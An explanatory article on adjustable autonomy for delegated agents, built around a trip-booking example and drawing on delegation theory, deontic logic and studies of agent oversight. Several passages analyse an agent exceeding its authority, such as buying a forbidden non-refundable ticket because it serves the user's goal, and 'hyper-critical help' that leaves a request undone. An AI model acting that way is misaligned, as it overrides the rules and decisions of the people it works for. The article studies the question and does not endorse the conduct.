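# Adjustable autonomy: how the limits on a delegated agent are represented and changed while it works

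## What adjusting an agent's autonomy means

Adjustable autonomy means changing, during a task, how much a software agent may decide and do on its own. The idea comes largely from robotics and spaceflight, where engineers needed machines that could run unattended for long stretches and still hand control to a person at short notice. It now applies equally to programs that write code or buy things for their users. Researchers study how people state the limits on an agent, who may change them, and how a decision passes from the agent to a person and back.

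Suppose an employee has to be in Vienna for a meeting and asks an agent to book the trip. The employee allows 500 euros for the flight and one night in a hotel, and wants the itinerary by six in the evening. The company's travel rules forbid non-refundable tickets. By mid-afternoon the agent has a refundable flight on hold until six for 320 euros and has found a room for 150, for a total of 470. Then the finance office cuts the budget to 400 euros. The agent asks the employee what to give up but gets no answer, because the employee is in a long meeting with the phone off. Meanwhile, a non-refundable seat on a better-timed flight becomes available for 210 euros. With the same hotel, the trip would cost 360 euros, which fits the new budget but breaks the travel rules.

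Four separate questions arise at this point:

- What may the agent do? Since the cut it may spend 400 euros, and it may not buy the cheap seat.
- Who may change that? The finance office can restore the money. Whether the employee can waive the rule on refunds depends on the company.
- When should a decision change hands? The agent could ask at once, keep looking for a cheaper room and ask at half past five, or never ask.
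- Can the receiver take the decision? The employee has every right to choose between the options and is not reading messages.

Solving one of these does not solve the others. Even a perfectly written refund rule doesn't help at six o'clock if nobody with the authority to waive it is available. A quick reply from the employee doesn't help either if only the finance office can grant what the agent needs.

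### Delegation and norms

In delegation, one party needs or wants another to take an action and includes that action in its own plan. This definition comes from Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 paper *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, which calls the delegator the "client" and the agent the "contractor". The paper treats a task as an action paired with the result it brings about, so anyone who delegates a result also delegates some action that produces it, even without knowing which. For example, the employee wants to be in Vienna with a bed for the night, but doesn't know which websites the agent will visit to arrange that.

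Delegating a task also means handing over some authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegation from merely dividing a job into parts, because the delegator also assigns responsibility and authority so that someone is accountable for the outcome. In the example, the agent receives authority to spend the company's money, which goes beyond being given a list of flights to compare.

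An agent's autonomy is the range of decisions and actions it may take without asking anyone. Norms set that range. A norm is a rule about what an agent may, must or must not do under stated conditions. A prohibition forbids an action, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, or a state of affairs, such as a total above 400 euros. An obligation requires an action or a state of affairs, usually by a deadline, such as getting the itinerary to the employee by six. A permission allows an action, either because a norm grants it or because no norm prohibits it. If no norm mentions enrolling the employee in the hotel's loyalty scheme, the agent has permission in the second sense but not the first. A designer has to decide which sense applies.

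Permission alone also leaves other people free to interfere. An entitlement is a claim that obliges someone else to cooperate, and institutional power is the authority to grant or withdraw permissions.

### Being able and being allowed

The agent in the example is able to buy the forbidden seat, since it has the card details and the airline's website will take them, but it does not have permission. An agent can also have permission to do something it is unable to do. This one may book any hotel under the limit, including one that takes reservations only by telephone, but it cannot book that hotel if it cannot make calls.

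Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that "autonomy" has at least two meanings. One is self-sufficiency, which increases as an agent depends less on its delegator for the resources the task needs. The other is the agent's freedom to decide. Giving an agent a company card makes it more self-sufficient but may not change which purchases it is free to make. Adjustable autonomy mostly concerns freedom to decide, though cutting off a resource is a common way to enforce a limit on that freedom.

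In November 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights on customers' behalf, as Stoltz (2026) reported in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* for the travel magazine AFAR. The ban limits what agents are allowed to do without making them any less able to fill in a booking form. Whether an airline can detect and block agents that ignore such a ban is a separate, technical question. In corporate travel, too, rules limit how an agent may use its abilities. *Business-travel payments provide an early test for agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) describes how the travel firm Amex GBT uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help business travellers search, plan and book, and to navigate their employers' travel policies.

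### Free in one matter, bound in another

It is rarely useful to ask whether an agent is autonomous without naming a decision. Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, illustrate this with a thermostat. People can argue at length about whether a thermostat is autonomous, but they should easily agree that it keeps a room within a temperature range by itself and does not choose the temperature. Barber and Martin therefore assess autonomy goal by goal. An agent's autonomy for a goal it is actively pursuing is the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by any other agent, human or software.

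Every agent is subject to some intervention, so the definition depends on which kinds count. Barber and Martin distinguish changing an agent's environment, influencing its beliefs, and taking part in its decisions about which goals and subgoals to pursue. Only the last affects autonomy in their sense. An airline selling out of seats changes the environment, and a colleague reporting that the hotel is noisy changes the agent's beliefs. When the employee tells the agent to book a train, the employee takes over part of the decision. The budget cut is harder to classify because the message also gives the agent information. Barber and Martin would have designers classify each interaction by its main effect, which here is to rule out plans the agent could have chosen an hour earlier. They concede that outsiders will often struggle to do this without knowing how the agent works internally.

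*Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998), a paper by engineers working with NASA, describes four ways in which one machine can be more autonomous than another: it carries out more complicated commands, runs more of its own subsystems, overrules a person at the controls in more situations, or works unattended for longer. A rover told to find evidence of layering in a rock has more autonomy than one told to drive straight for ten metres. A rover that steers itself while an astronaut operates its camera has less autonomy than one that does both. Because these four things can change independently, autonomy is difficult to put on a single scale.

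In late 2026, OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, could shop with a digital wallet that replaces the user's card details with a payment token. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks the card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint check. The agent therefore has some latitude in shopping but cannot pay without the user's approval. Steele adds that OpenAI wants the agents to have more control eventually. A new default in a later version of the product would widen their autonomy, but adjustable autonomy in the strict sense requires that an agent's limits can be changed during a task.

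### Who makes the change

Definitions of adjustable autonomy differ on who adjusts the agent's level of autonomy. For Dorais and colleagues, it may be a human user, another system or the autonomous system itself. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) use the term for entities varying their own autonomy, typically by passing decisions to human users. The broader definition is more useful for the Vienna trip, where the finance office made the change that caused the trouble.

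In the familiar case, the delegator makes the adjustment. The employee could have raised the limit, called off the search or told the agent to stop asking about hotels. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this kind of behaviour among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default requires the user to approve each action. It found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic interprets this difference as growing trust, which is plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing from the start to let the agent work without manual approval. Users also step in after work has begun, and about 5% of interruptions in a large sample were made to change the requirements.

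An agent can adjust its own autonomy in either direction. It narrows its autonomy when it stops to ask about something it could have settled alone. In Anthropic's data, 11% of the times Claude Code stopped itself were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and another 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. These shares are approximate because Claude itself sorted the stops into categories. Widening its autonomy is more delicate. Falcone and Castelfranchi want agents that will sometimes go beyond the literal request, because a delegator with limited knowledge may ask for something useless or self-defeating. They expect most of these initiatives to cause no conflict, since the agent means to help and the delegator usually welcomes it. But they also describe a conflict over role and status, in which the agent does more than its delegator permits, and they expect serious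 cases especially in organisations. Buying the 210-euro seat would be an example, because the agent isn't permitted to make that decision even though the purchase serves the employee's aim and saves the company money.

Third parties also set limits, often without consulting the delegator or the agent. An administrator can change the rules for every agent in a company at once. United's ban on booking by agents applies even to customers who would let an agent book for them, and the employee can't lift it by instructing the agent. The agent's designer therefore has to decide who prevails when the delegator, the administrator and an outside business disagree.

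### Handing over a decision

Transfer of control means passing the right to make a particular decision from one party to another. The norms may stay the same. When the agent asks the employee to choose between a cheaper hotel and a worse flight, for example, the 400-euro budget and the rule on refunds still apply.

Scerri and colleagues say the central problem of the field is deciding whether and when to make such transfers. They describe a tension between asking the person, who often knows more and would decide better, and limiting interruptions, which are disruptive and may go unanswered. Much earlier work treated this as a single choice between acting alone and handing over the decision and waiting for a reply. Scerri and colleagues argue that in teams either choice can fail badly. Waiting would lose the flight, which is held only until six, while acting alone might put the employee in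 a hotel an hour from the meeting.

Their formal description of the problem assumes that an agent that transfers control has no guarantee of when the answer will come or how good it will be. Much everyday talk of "keeping a human in the loop" leaves this out. Sometimes the agent cannot tell whether the other party is able to decide, or even knows that the decision is now theirs, as when the request sits in an unread email. The employee in the meeting is in that position, so nobody is making the decision even though it has formally been transferred to a person.

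### Where the term came from

NASA engineers were using the term by 1998, for practical reasons. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover there by hand for a long mission. Astronauts on Mars could, but their time is scarce. Dorais and colleagues worked from a plan that gave each crew member about an hour a day to monitor, maintain and repair equipment during a stay of some 600 days. In a 90-day ground test with far fewer systems and round-the-clock outside support, four crew members had each spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair alone.

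Full autonomy was not suitable either. No rover of the time could carry out a command to go out for ten days and bring back interesting samples, and a scientist might want to take over the camera while the rover drove on. Dorais and colleagues also argued that a system that can call on a person for help is simpler to design, because much of the effort in building a fully autonomous system goes into situations it will hardly ever meet. They wanted safeguards too, so that an astronaut who took the controls could not overturn the rover or drain its batteries by accident.

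In March 1999, the artificial intelligence society AAAI held a symposium called "Agents with Adjustable Autonomy" in Palo Alto, California. The call for papers, which Falcone and Castelfranchi quote, defined the topic as "dynamically adjusting the level of autonomy of an agent depending on the situation". The 25 papers in AAAI's *Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* covered applications well beyond space, including refineries, factory cells, remotely driven vehicles, route advice for drivers and scheduling among competitors, and one paper dealt with norms.

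### Agents that work for hours

When a task takes a minute, a delegator can set the limits beforehand and correct them before the next task. The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is that a budget, a rule or the delegator's wishes will change before it finishes.

Most runs are still short. In early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks or is stopped, was about 45 seconds. The change was in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. Anthropic also mentions systems of several agents that operate for hours, and Tomašev and colleagues' framework includes tasks lasting days or weeks.

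The jobs that people can hand over have grown faster. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task by the time a human expert would need for it. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated that the best model had even odds of completing software tasks of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found continued rapid gains that were becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news account of the update that relies partly on another outlet's reporting, gives the new length as about a working week.

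These figures indicate how much work people can hand over at once, and a week's work contains many more unforeseen choices than an hour's. They don't show how long a set of limits has to last, because they count hours of human effort and an agent may need far fewer to do the same work. Faisal also reports that the same models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer. Deciding whether to give up the convenient hotel or the convenient flight is a small example.

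## What is handed over when a task is delegated

An employee who asks an agent to book a trip hands over decisions as well as work. The number of decisions depends on how the request is worded, who checks the booking, and whether the agent may depart from the request. Falcone and Castelfranchi built their 1999 theory of delegation around these differences so that a designer could state what changes when someone adjusts an agent's autonomy.

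They describe delegation through the beliefs and goals of the two parties. In a software agent, a belief is information the program holds about the world, and a goal is a state it works to bring about. They write a task as (α, g), where α is the action and g is its result. For the Vienna trip, α might be buying a particular ticket and g having a seat on a flight that lands before the meeting. An agent adopts a task when it takes on the goal because the delegator has it, and keeps that goal only as long as the delegator does. If the employee's meeting is cancelled, the agent has no reason of its own to keep looking for flights.

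### Relying on someone, with or without an agreement

In this theory, people can delegate without asking for anything. Suppose a colleague in Vienna always emails directions to the meeting room the evening before. The employee counts on that email and doesn't look up the address. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation, because the delegator exploits something another party will do anyway, perhaps without that party knowing. It requires six things of the delegator:

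1. The delegator wants the task done.
2. The delegator believes another party is able to do it.
3. The delegator believes that party will do it in time and, if the party is capable of intentions, intends to.
4. The delegator prefers to get the task done this way.
5. The delegator has the goal of getting it done through that party.
6. While relying on that party, the delegator has the goal of not doing the task personally.

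The first four amount to trust, and the last two amount to a decision to act on that trust, so an employee who trusted the colleague completely but looked up the address anyway would not be delegating.

In strict delegation, the delegator asks the agent to do a task and the agent, which must believe it can do it, agrees. All six conditions then become mutual beliefs: both parties hold them, and each knows the other does. The parties also share four mutual beliefs about the agent: that it believes it can do the task, believes the delegator wants it done, intends to do it for the delegator, and has committed itself to the delegator to do it.

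Because of that commitment, an agent that accepts the trip and then forgets the hotel has broken an agreement. The employee may get lost if the colleague forgets the email, but can't accuse anyone of breaking a promise. An agreement also has terms that the two sides can renegotiate halfway through the task.

Some researchers would not count weak delegation as delegation. Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, treat delegation as an act of communication meant to get the hearer to do something, which excludes a colleague who never received a request. Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, acknowledges that delegation in organisations usually has a narrower meaning, in which the delegator also empowers the other party and passes on resources and some responsibility or duty. The booking agent fits this narrower notion because it has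 a request to fulfil and a company card to use. The broad notion is still useful because the same agent depends on many parties with which it has no agreement. For example, it relies on the airline's website to show current fares, and its plan fails if the site doesn't.

### Closed and open delegation

In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call closed delegation, the delegator specifies the task completely and expects only execution. "Buy the 320-euro refundable ticket on the 7:10 flight" is close to this. Open delegation names a result and leaves the agent to find the means, as in "Get me to Vienna before the meeting for under 500 euros." Many requests fall between the two.

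A request can also leave open whether and when to act. "If the fare drops below 300 euros, buy the ticket" states its condition in full, so the agent only has to test it. With "If it makes sense, move me to an earlier flight", the agent also has to work out what makes sense. Falcone and Castelfranchi write this open conditional as "If it is the case, then do x", without specifying what "it" is. They add that even a stated condition can leave room for judgement when testing it is complicated. For example, the agent may have to decide whether to count the baggage fee as part of the fare.

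Delegators leave tasks open partly to avoid planning the details. But Falcone and Castelfranchi think some openness is unavoidable, because the delegator doesn't know enough about the place and time in which the agent will act. The employee can't specify at nine in the morning which hotel to book at four, because nobody yet knows which hotels will have rooms. Even an agent with a completely specified task has to monitor and adapt its actions as it works. Because the delegator's knowledge is limited, they expect agents to be most useful where the delegator lacks the local knowledge, expertise or speed to do the job.

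When a delegator does not fully specify an action, the agent must also find a plan, apply it and sometimes choose between alternatives. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the decisions delegated in this way the agent's discretion. They distinguish executive autonomy, in which the agent only carries out a given plan, from planning autonomy, in which it chooses its own plan for a given goal. They also mention goal autonomy, in which the agent has its own goals, but leave it out of their analysis. Their theory therefore covers agents that mean to help, possibly in unwelcome ways, but not agents that pursue something else.

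They note that the more an agent can reason and choose for itself, the more likely it is to produce something the delegator did not expect. Leaving tasks open can also mean that nobody knows the whole plan, even though each part is known to someone. If the employee gives the trip to an agent and the slides to a colleague, and leaves both tasks open, the agent may know nothing about the slides and the employee may not know how either job is getting done.

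### Who checks the result

A delegator still has to settle who will check whether the task succeeded. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities. An employee who has an agent book travel can read the confirmation personally, let the agent confirm its own booking, ask a third party such as the company's travel desk to check, or leave the booking unchecked. People often settle this implicitly, through their roles or how they have worked together before.

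According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, an agent gains autonomy when the delegator stops checking its work or leaves the checking to the agent, even if the task stays the same. An employee who stops reading the confirmations therefore gives the agent more autonomy, perhaps without meaning to. The agent may behave exactly as before, but the employee is now less likely to discover its mistakes before reaching the hotel desk.

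### Levels of help

How much the agent decides depends on the delegator, but also on how the agent takes up the task. If the employee says, "Book the 320-euro refundable flight and the 150-euro room," the agent could respond with any of five levels of help that Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish. *Redefining User Expectations* (Cantucci, Falcone and Marini, 2023) lists seven, adding two in which the agent does only part of the task.

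| Level | What the agent does | In the Vienna trip |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Does exactly what the delegator asked | Books that flight and that room |
| Sub-help | Achieves only part of the task | Books the flight but not the room |
| Overhelp | Keeps to the delegator's plan and does more | Books both and adds a ticket for the airport train |
| Critical help | Achieves the results that matter by a different plan | Books the room, and a train to Vienna that arrives in time |
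| Critical sub-help | Changes the plan and achieves only part of the task | Books the train but not the room |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and does more | Books the train and the room, and moves a call that clashes with the journey |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the delegator overlooked and leaves the request undone | Notices a clash with a hospital appointment, books nothing and arranges for the employee to join by video |

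The same action can be a different level of help depending on the request. Booking the train is critical help if the employee asked for a flight, but literal help if the employee only asked to be in Vienna by a certain time. The employee and the agent may also interpret the same request differently. An employee who says "get me a flight" may care only about arriving, while the agent treats flying as a requirement.

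An agent that helps at a different level than the delegator intended can cause what Falcone and Castelfranchi call a collaborative conflict, in which the agent means well but the delegator objects. They think most initiatives cause no such conflict because the delegator has entitled the agent to take them. This means both sides know the delegator is committed not to oppose the agent's action or be surprised by it. The entitlement binds only the delegator, not others such as the airline.

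The delegator may still have good reasons to object. One is poor coordination. If a colleague has arranged to meet the employee at the airport, switching to the train disrupts that arrangement, even if the switch looked sensible to the agent. Another is disagreement about results, as when the employee knows from experience that the train usually runs late. Falcone and Castelfranchi concede that conflicts over role and status, such as one over the non-refundable seat, fall outside an analysis based on plans. Whether the agent may buy that seat depends on the company's rules, which are not part of the employee's plan for the trip.

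### Adjustment from either side

In 1999 Falcone and Castelfranchi left out how the levels should change while a task is under way. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, took up that question. They describe adjustment as bilateral, because the delegator and the agent can both make it, and as bidirectional, because autonomy can grow or shrink. It is also multidimensional, since it can affect any of the following:

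- how open the delegation is
- how far the agent may take the initiative in starting or reopening negotiations, which they call meta-autonomy
- how much checking there is, and of what kind
- how strong the delegation is in terms of interaction between the parties

A delegation can become more open while the checking becomes stricter. Halfway through the afternoon, the employee might let the agent consider any hotel in Vienna but ask to see each one before it pays. There is then no single answer to whether the agent has more autonomy than before.

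Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a delegator changes an agent's autonomy because of a crisis of trust. Their 1999 paper had already divided trust into parts. A delegator may trust an agent to find a plan but not to choose between plans, or to carry one out but not to judge whether it worked. A delegator who loses confidence in one of these abilities can take back only that part of the task. An agent changes its own autonomy when it has more or less confidence in itself or in the circumstances than the delegator does. For example, a booking agent that can't make sense of a fare's conditions has a reason to return the decision about that fare to the employee.

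The budget cut in the Vienna trip fits this account poorly. The finance office made the cut because it had less money to spend, not because it lost trust in the agent, which it may not even know exists. The office is also neither the delegator nor the agent, so it has no obvious place in a two-party theory. The theory works best for two parties who deal with each other directly and differ over what the agent can do.

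### Trials with robots

Twenty years later, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2021) tested these ideas on robots in *Investigating Adjustable Social Autonomy in Human Robot Interaction*. An agent that goes beyond the literal request needs a model of what the person wants, including wishes the person never stated. If the model is wrong, the help is likely to be wrong too, so the robot they designed also learns how far to trust its own ability to perceive and model users.

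They tested this design in a simulated experiment in which the robot's perception and modelling gradually got worse. In the journal version, *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, they attribute the robot's ability to keep users highly satisfied despite this decline to what it had learned about its own reliability. This is plausible, since a robot that has learned that it often misreads people has reason to be careful about overriding their requests. But they built the simulation to demonstrate this effect, so it mainly shows that the design can work as intended, not whether real people want such help.

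Cantucci and Falcone (2022), in *Collaborative Autonomy*, then ran a pilot study in which 26 people interacted with Nao, a small humanoid robot playing a museum assistant. A larger trial by Cantucci, Falcone and Marini put the same kind of robot in the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome, where 84 visitors each took two virtual tours on a screen. The robot first asked about their favourite and least favourite artistic periods and how much crowding they could tolerate. For the literal tour, it picked the most relevant works from the period the visitor had named. For the critical tour, it also considered important works from other periods and tried to avoid crowded rooms, which the researchers simulated with visual and background noise. The trial was designed partly to separate the outcome from how the robot reached it, so visitors rated both on five-point scales.

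Critical help raised ratings of the tour by about 12% and lowered ratings of the robot's behaviour by about 9%, according to the statistical model. Visitors also found the robot's choices more pleasantly surprising. Cantucci, Falcone and Marini had expected critical help to score higher on both ratings. They suggest that people can like the result of an agent's initiative and still feel uneasy about the initiative itself.

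Several details weaken that interpretation. The 12% figure compares visitors who were equally satisfied with the robot's behaviour, but critical help reduced that satisfaction, so its overall effect on enjoyment of the tour may be smaller. The improvement was also significant only among visitors who had the critical tour first. Perhaps people enjoyed whichever tour came first, which would enlarge the difference in one group and hide it in the other. The question about behaviour favoured literal help, because visitors had to compare the robot's choice with the tastes they had expressed at the start. The robot also picked the order of the two tours at random, so the trial compares two fixed levels of help and provides little evidence about whether a robot can choose well between them.

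### Choosing a level

The theory has the same gap. At half past five, with the employee still unreachable and the refundable flight on hold until six, the Vienna agent could book the flight and leave the hotel for later (sub-help), look for a train (critical help), or conclude that the employee should attend by video (hyper-critical help). Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms describe each option accurately but don't rank them. Their 2001 paper gives reasons for changing an agent's autonomy and some preliminary hints about protocols for doing so. But a designer who knows that falling trust is a reason for a change still doesn't know how far trust must fall, or whether to respond with a narrower task or a stricter check.

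A designer also can't just rank the levels and instruct the agent to stay below a certain one. Overhelp adds to the delegator's plan and critical help replaces it, and neither clearly takes the greater liberty. Adding a 10-euro train ticket is a smaller step than cancelling a flight, but adding a week's holiday is a larger one. A rule for choosing would have to weigh the stakes, the chance that the employee replies in time and the harm waiting could do, as later work on transfer of control tries to do. The classification is still useful for describing what went wrong. "The agent changed the plan when I wanted it only to add to it" is a more precise complaint than "the agent had too much autonomy", and it suggests a different correction.

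### Who is responsible after the handover

Delegating a task does not settle who is responsible for it. *A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) represents responsibility with two operators. S(x, A) means that x is responsible for achieving a state of affairs A, and T(x, α) means that x is responsible for the performance of an action α. Neither requires x to do the work personally. Having separate operators lets a delegator hand over an action without stating its purpose, or a result without stating the means. Norman and Reed consider this more flexible than Falcone and Castelfranchi's pairing of action and result.

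Delegation appears when one operator is placed inside the other. Let x be the employee, y the agent and α the purchase of a ticket. Then S(x, T(y, α)) means that the employee is responsible for the agent's being responsible for the purchase. Two conclusions follow:

- T(y, α): the agent is responsible for the purchase.
- T(x, α): the employee is responsible for it too.

The second follows from an axiom based on an old legal principle, that a person who acts through someone else is treated as having acted themselves. Someone who delegates a task therefore shares responsibility for it with whoever carries it out. The employee is still partly responsible for the ticket, even though the agent clicked the button.

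The result is less clear when the delegator only makes a later action possible. In Norman and Reed's example, a consultant releases a patient from a closed psychiatric ward, and the patient goes home and kills his family. Under one axiom, the consultant is responsible for the possibility of the killings, which might support a charge of negligence. Under a stronger axiom, the consultant could be responsible for the killings themselves, which could support a much graver charge. Norman and Reed argue against adopting the stronger axiom in many social systems and think legal systems do not generally accept it. By the same reasoning, a finance office that gives an agent a company card is responsible for making overspending possible, but not automatically for the overspending.

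The logic can also express limits on passing a task along. An employee might choose a particular agent because it is good at reading fare conditions, and not want it to give the job to another program. Norman and Reed add a condition to the instruction, so that y is to be responsible for α but not for any other agent's being responsible for α. Forbidding the act of delegating would not work, because an agent can delegate in many ways and no single action covers them all. The condition still allows for another program that already had the job for some other reason. Whether the agent's permissions pass to a helper along with the task depends on the norms.

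In Norman and Reed's account, a delegator who addresses several agents at once makes each responsible for the others' part as well as its own. If a manager tells Alice and John that at least one of them must prepare a presentation, each is responsible for making sure that one of them does. If the instruction were read simply as "Alice or John", neither would have to find out what the other was doing. Two booking agents given such an instruction could each assume that the other had reserved the hotel.

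In Norman and Reed's logic, an agent is responsible for a result only if the result comes about. If the agent has booked nothing by six o'clock, the logic does not describe it as responsible for a booking, and the broken commitment has to be recorded separately, as a norm the agent failed to meet. Norman and Reed also leave out cause and effect, so deciding who is to blame for a side effect requires further knowledge of the domain. They accept that a complete account would need beliefs, trust and monitoring, which Falcone and Castelfranchi supply. Neither theory covers whether the agent was allowed to buy the non-refundable seat. That depends on the company's rules, which have to be written in a form the agent can apply.

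## Representing permission, prohibition and entitlement

A company might write its travel rule as "no non-refundable tickets". To apply this, a program needs to be told whom the rule covers, which purchases fall under it, when it holds and what to do if another instruction contradicts it. It also needs fixed relations between "must", "may" and "must not", so that it can derive one norm from another. Philosophers study those relations in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and computer scientists have adapted their work for software agents.

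### How obligation, permission and prohibition relate

Deontic logic writes OA for "A is obligatory", PA for "A is permissible" and FA for "A is forbidden". The sign ¬ means "not". Each notion can be defined from the others:

- PA = ¬O¬A: A is permissible if there is no obligation to avoid it.
- FA = O¬A: A is forbidden if there is an obligation to avoid it.
- OA = ¬P¬A: A is obligatory if leaving it undone is not permissible.

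Philosophers were using these equivalences by the fourteenth century, as Gabbay, Horty and colleagues recount in the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*. The equivalences let a company state its refund rule as either a duty to buy only refundable tickets or a ban on buying non-refundable ones, and a program can treat the two as the same. If both A and ¬A are permissible, the agent is free to do either, such as choosing a window seat or not choosing one.

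Sergot's *Normative Positions* sets out the principles of standard deontic logic. An obligation to bring about both A and B amounts to an obligation to bring about A and another to bring about B. Logically equivalent statements have the same status, and nothing impossible is obligatory. It follows from these principles that whatever is obligatory is also permissible.

A program that applied these principles mechanically would draw false conclusions. Suppose the agent has exceeded its budget and ought to report the overspending. Let A be "the agent reports its overspending" and B be "the agent has overspent". Nobody can report overspending that didn't happen, so A is equivalent to "A and B". If A is obligatory, then "A and B" is too, and so is B, so the agent would conclude that it ought to overspend. Stephen Langton (1150–1228) noticed the same difficulty in reasoning about the will, since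 a man who wills to visit his sick father does not thereby will his father to be sick.

The standard principles also rule out conflicts between obligations. If the employee tells the agent to buy a certain ticket and the company tells it not to, the two obligations combine into an obligation to buy and not buy, which the logic treats as a contradiction. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, therefore consider the early systems unsuitable for analysing reasoning about norms. An agent that takes instructions from several people who don't consult one another will regularly meet such conflicts.

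### Weak and strong permission

An action is weakly permitted if nothing forbids it (PA = ¬O¬A), while strong permission requires a norm that grants it. Broersen and colleagues describe as naive the old assumption that permission is merely the dual of obligation. They report that logicians now also study explicit permissions and permissions that make an exception to an existing obligation.

The difference between weak and strong permission matters most when an agent could take an action that nobody foresaw. Suppose that while the agent is holding the refundable flight to Vienna, the airline offers 50 euros to anyone who will move to a flight an hour earlier. Neither the employee nor the company has mentioned such offers. If weak permission is enough, the agent may accept because no rule forbids it, even if the employee can't leave home that early. If the agent needs strong permission, it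 has to decline or ask, and it may lose the 50 euros while it waits for the employee to come out of the meeting.

Whoever writes the rules has to foresee the harmful actions under weak permission and the useful ones under strong permission. Foreseeing the useful actions is difficult in open delegation, since people leave a task open partly because they can't predict what it will involve. A designer could address this by granting permissions broadly, for example for any free flight change that still gets the traveller there before the meeting. A designer could also let weak permission suffice for searching and comparing, where mistakes do little harm, and require strong permission for payments.

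Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, let the designer decide whether agents need explicit permission for every action, because this depends on how much autonomy the agents are supposed to have. Under the strict option, whatever is not explicitly permitted is prohibited. They mention the Java programming language's security model and the Unix file system as examples. Security engineers call this a closed policy and the opposite default an open policy.

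The two kinds of permission also behave differently when someone adds a rule. If the finance office bans flight changes, a weak permission to change flights disappears, because it was only the absence of such a ban. An explicit permission remains on record and contradicts the ban, so the system has to decide which one applies. Broersen and colleagues mention an even stronger kind, dynamic permission, which limits what anyone can forbid later, as a constitutional right does.

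### What other people owe the agent

Suppose the employee's meeting moves to another week and the agent has to cancel the refundable ticket. The agent may ask the airline for a refund, since no rule forbids asking, but this permission does not oblige the airline to answer. If the ticket's terms promise a refund, the airline has a duty to the traveller to process the request. The agent, acting for the traveller, then has an entitlement as well as a permission.

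The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld drew this distinction in 1913. In his scheme, a right (also called a claim) is always matched by somebody else's duty, while a privilege is only the absence of a duty on the person who has it. Sergot gives the relations in a semi-formal notation:

- Right(x, y, F) ↔ Duty(y, x, F): x has a right against y that y do F exactly when y owes x a duty to do F.
- Privilege(x, y, F) ↔ ¬Duty(x, y, not-F): x has a privilege against y to do F exactly when x does not owe y a duty to refrain from F.

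In the refund case, x is the traveller, whom the agent represents, and y is the airline. The privilege concerns x's sending the request, while the right concerns y's processing it. Permissions place no duty on anyone else, so an agent can have any number of them and still have no entitlement.

Some permissions protect the holder from interference without entitling them to help. Sergot adapts an example about two neighbours, a and b, and a fence on their shared boundary. Let F stand for "there is a fence" and EₐF for "a sees to it that there is a fence". The formula PEₐF ∧ ¬PE_b¬F means that a may put up a fence and b may not see to it that there is no fence. It doesn't require b to help build one. Sergot warns that the formula only approximates a's protection, since b could also interfere by stopping a from acting, and even a failed attempt to interfere might infringe a's rights.

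Rules written for computers often don't specify which of these relations applies. Sergot discusses a university car park in which administrators may park. If that is only a privilege, an administrator who finds the barrier down has no complaint against the gatekeeper. If it is a claim against the gatekeeper, the gatekeeper must raise the barrier. The administrator may have a claim against the gatekeeper but not against other drivers, who can take the last space first. Sergot compares the car park to a computer file and the gatekeeper to a program that controls access to it.

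Logicians have tried to list all the possible combinations of permission and obligation for two parties and one state of affairs. Stig Kanger found 26. Lars Lindahl refined these into 35, or 127 when the parties' actions are considered jointly, and a still finer analysis yields 255. Sergot wrote a program that helps a designer find the right combination by asking a series of questions, about a dozen for a simple part of the car park example. The exercise can expose gaps in a rule, such as whether an administrator with two cars may park both at once. But Sergot concedes that the most complex versions, which cover one party's control over another, may offer "a level of precision that is simply unusable in practice".

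### Entitlements between computer systems

*Contractual Access Control* (Firozabadi and Sergot, 2004) approaches access to computer resources through contracts. With two colleagues, Firozabadi and Sergot also designed a way to record such contracts and check whether the parties keep them. *A Framework for Contractual Resource Sharing in Coalitions* (Sadighi Firozabadi, Sergot and colleagues, 2004) describes organisations that share resources but still manage their own.

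A contract in this framework consists mainly of obligations, each recording a provider, the members it must provide for, an amount of some resource and a period. In one example, a Swedish research institute owes each of two universities 600 hours of network bandwidth at a stated capacity between July and December 2003. The provider then publishes a local policy listing what it promises to release and when. A program can compare the policy with the contract before any member requests resources.

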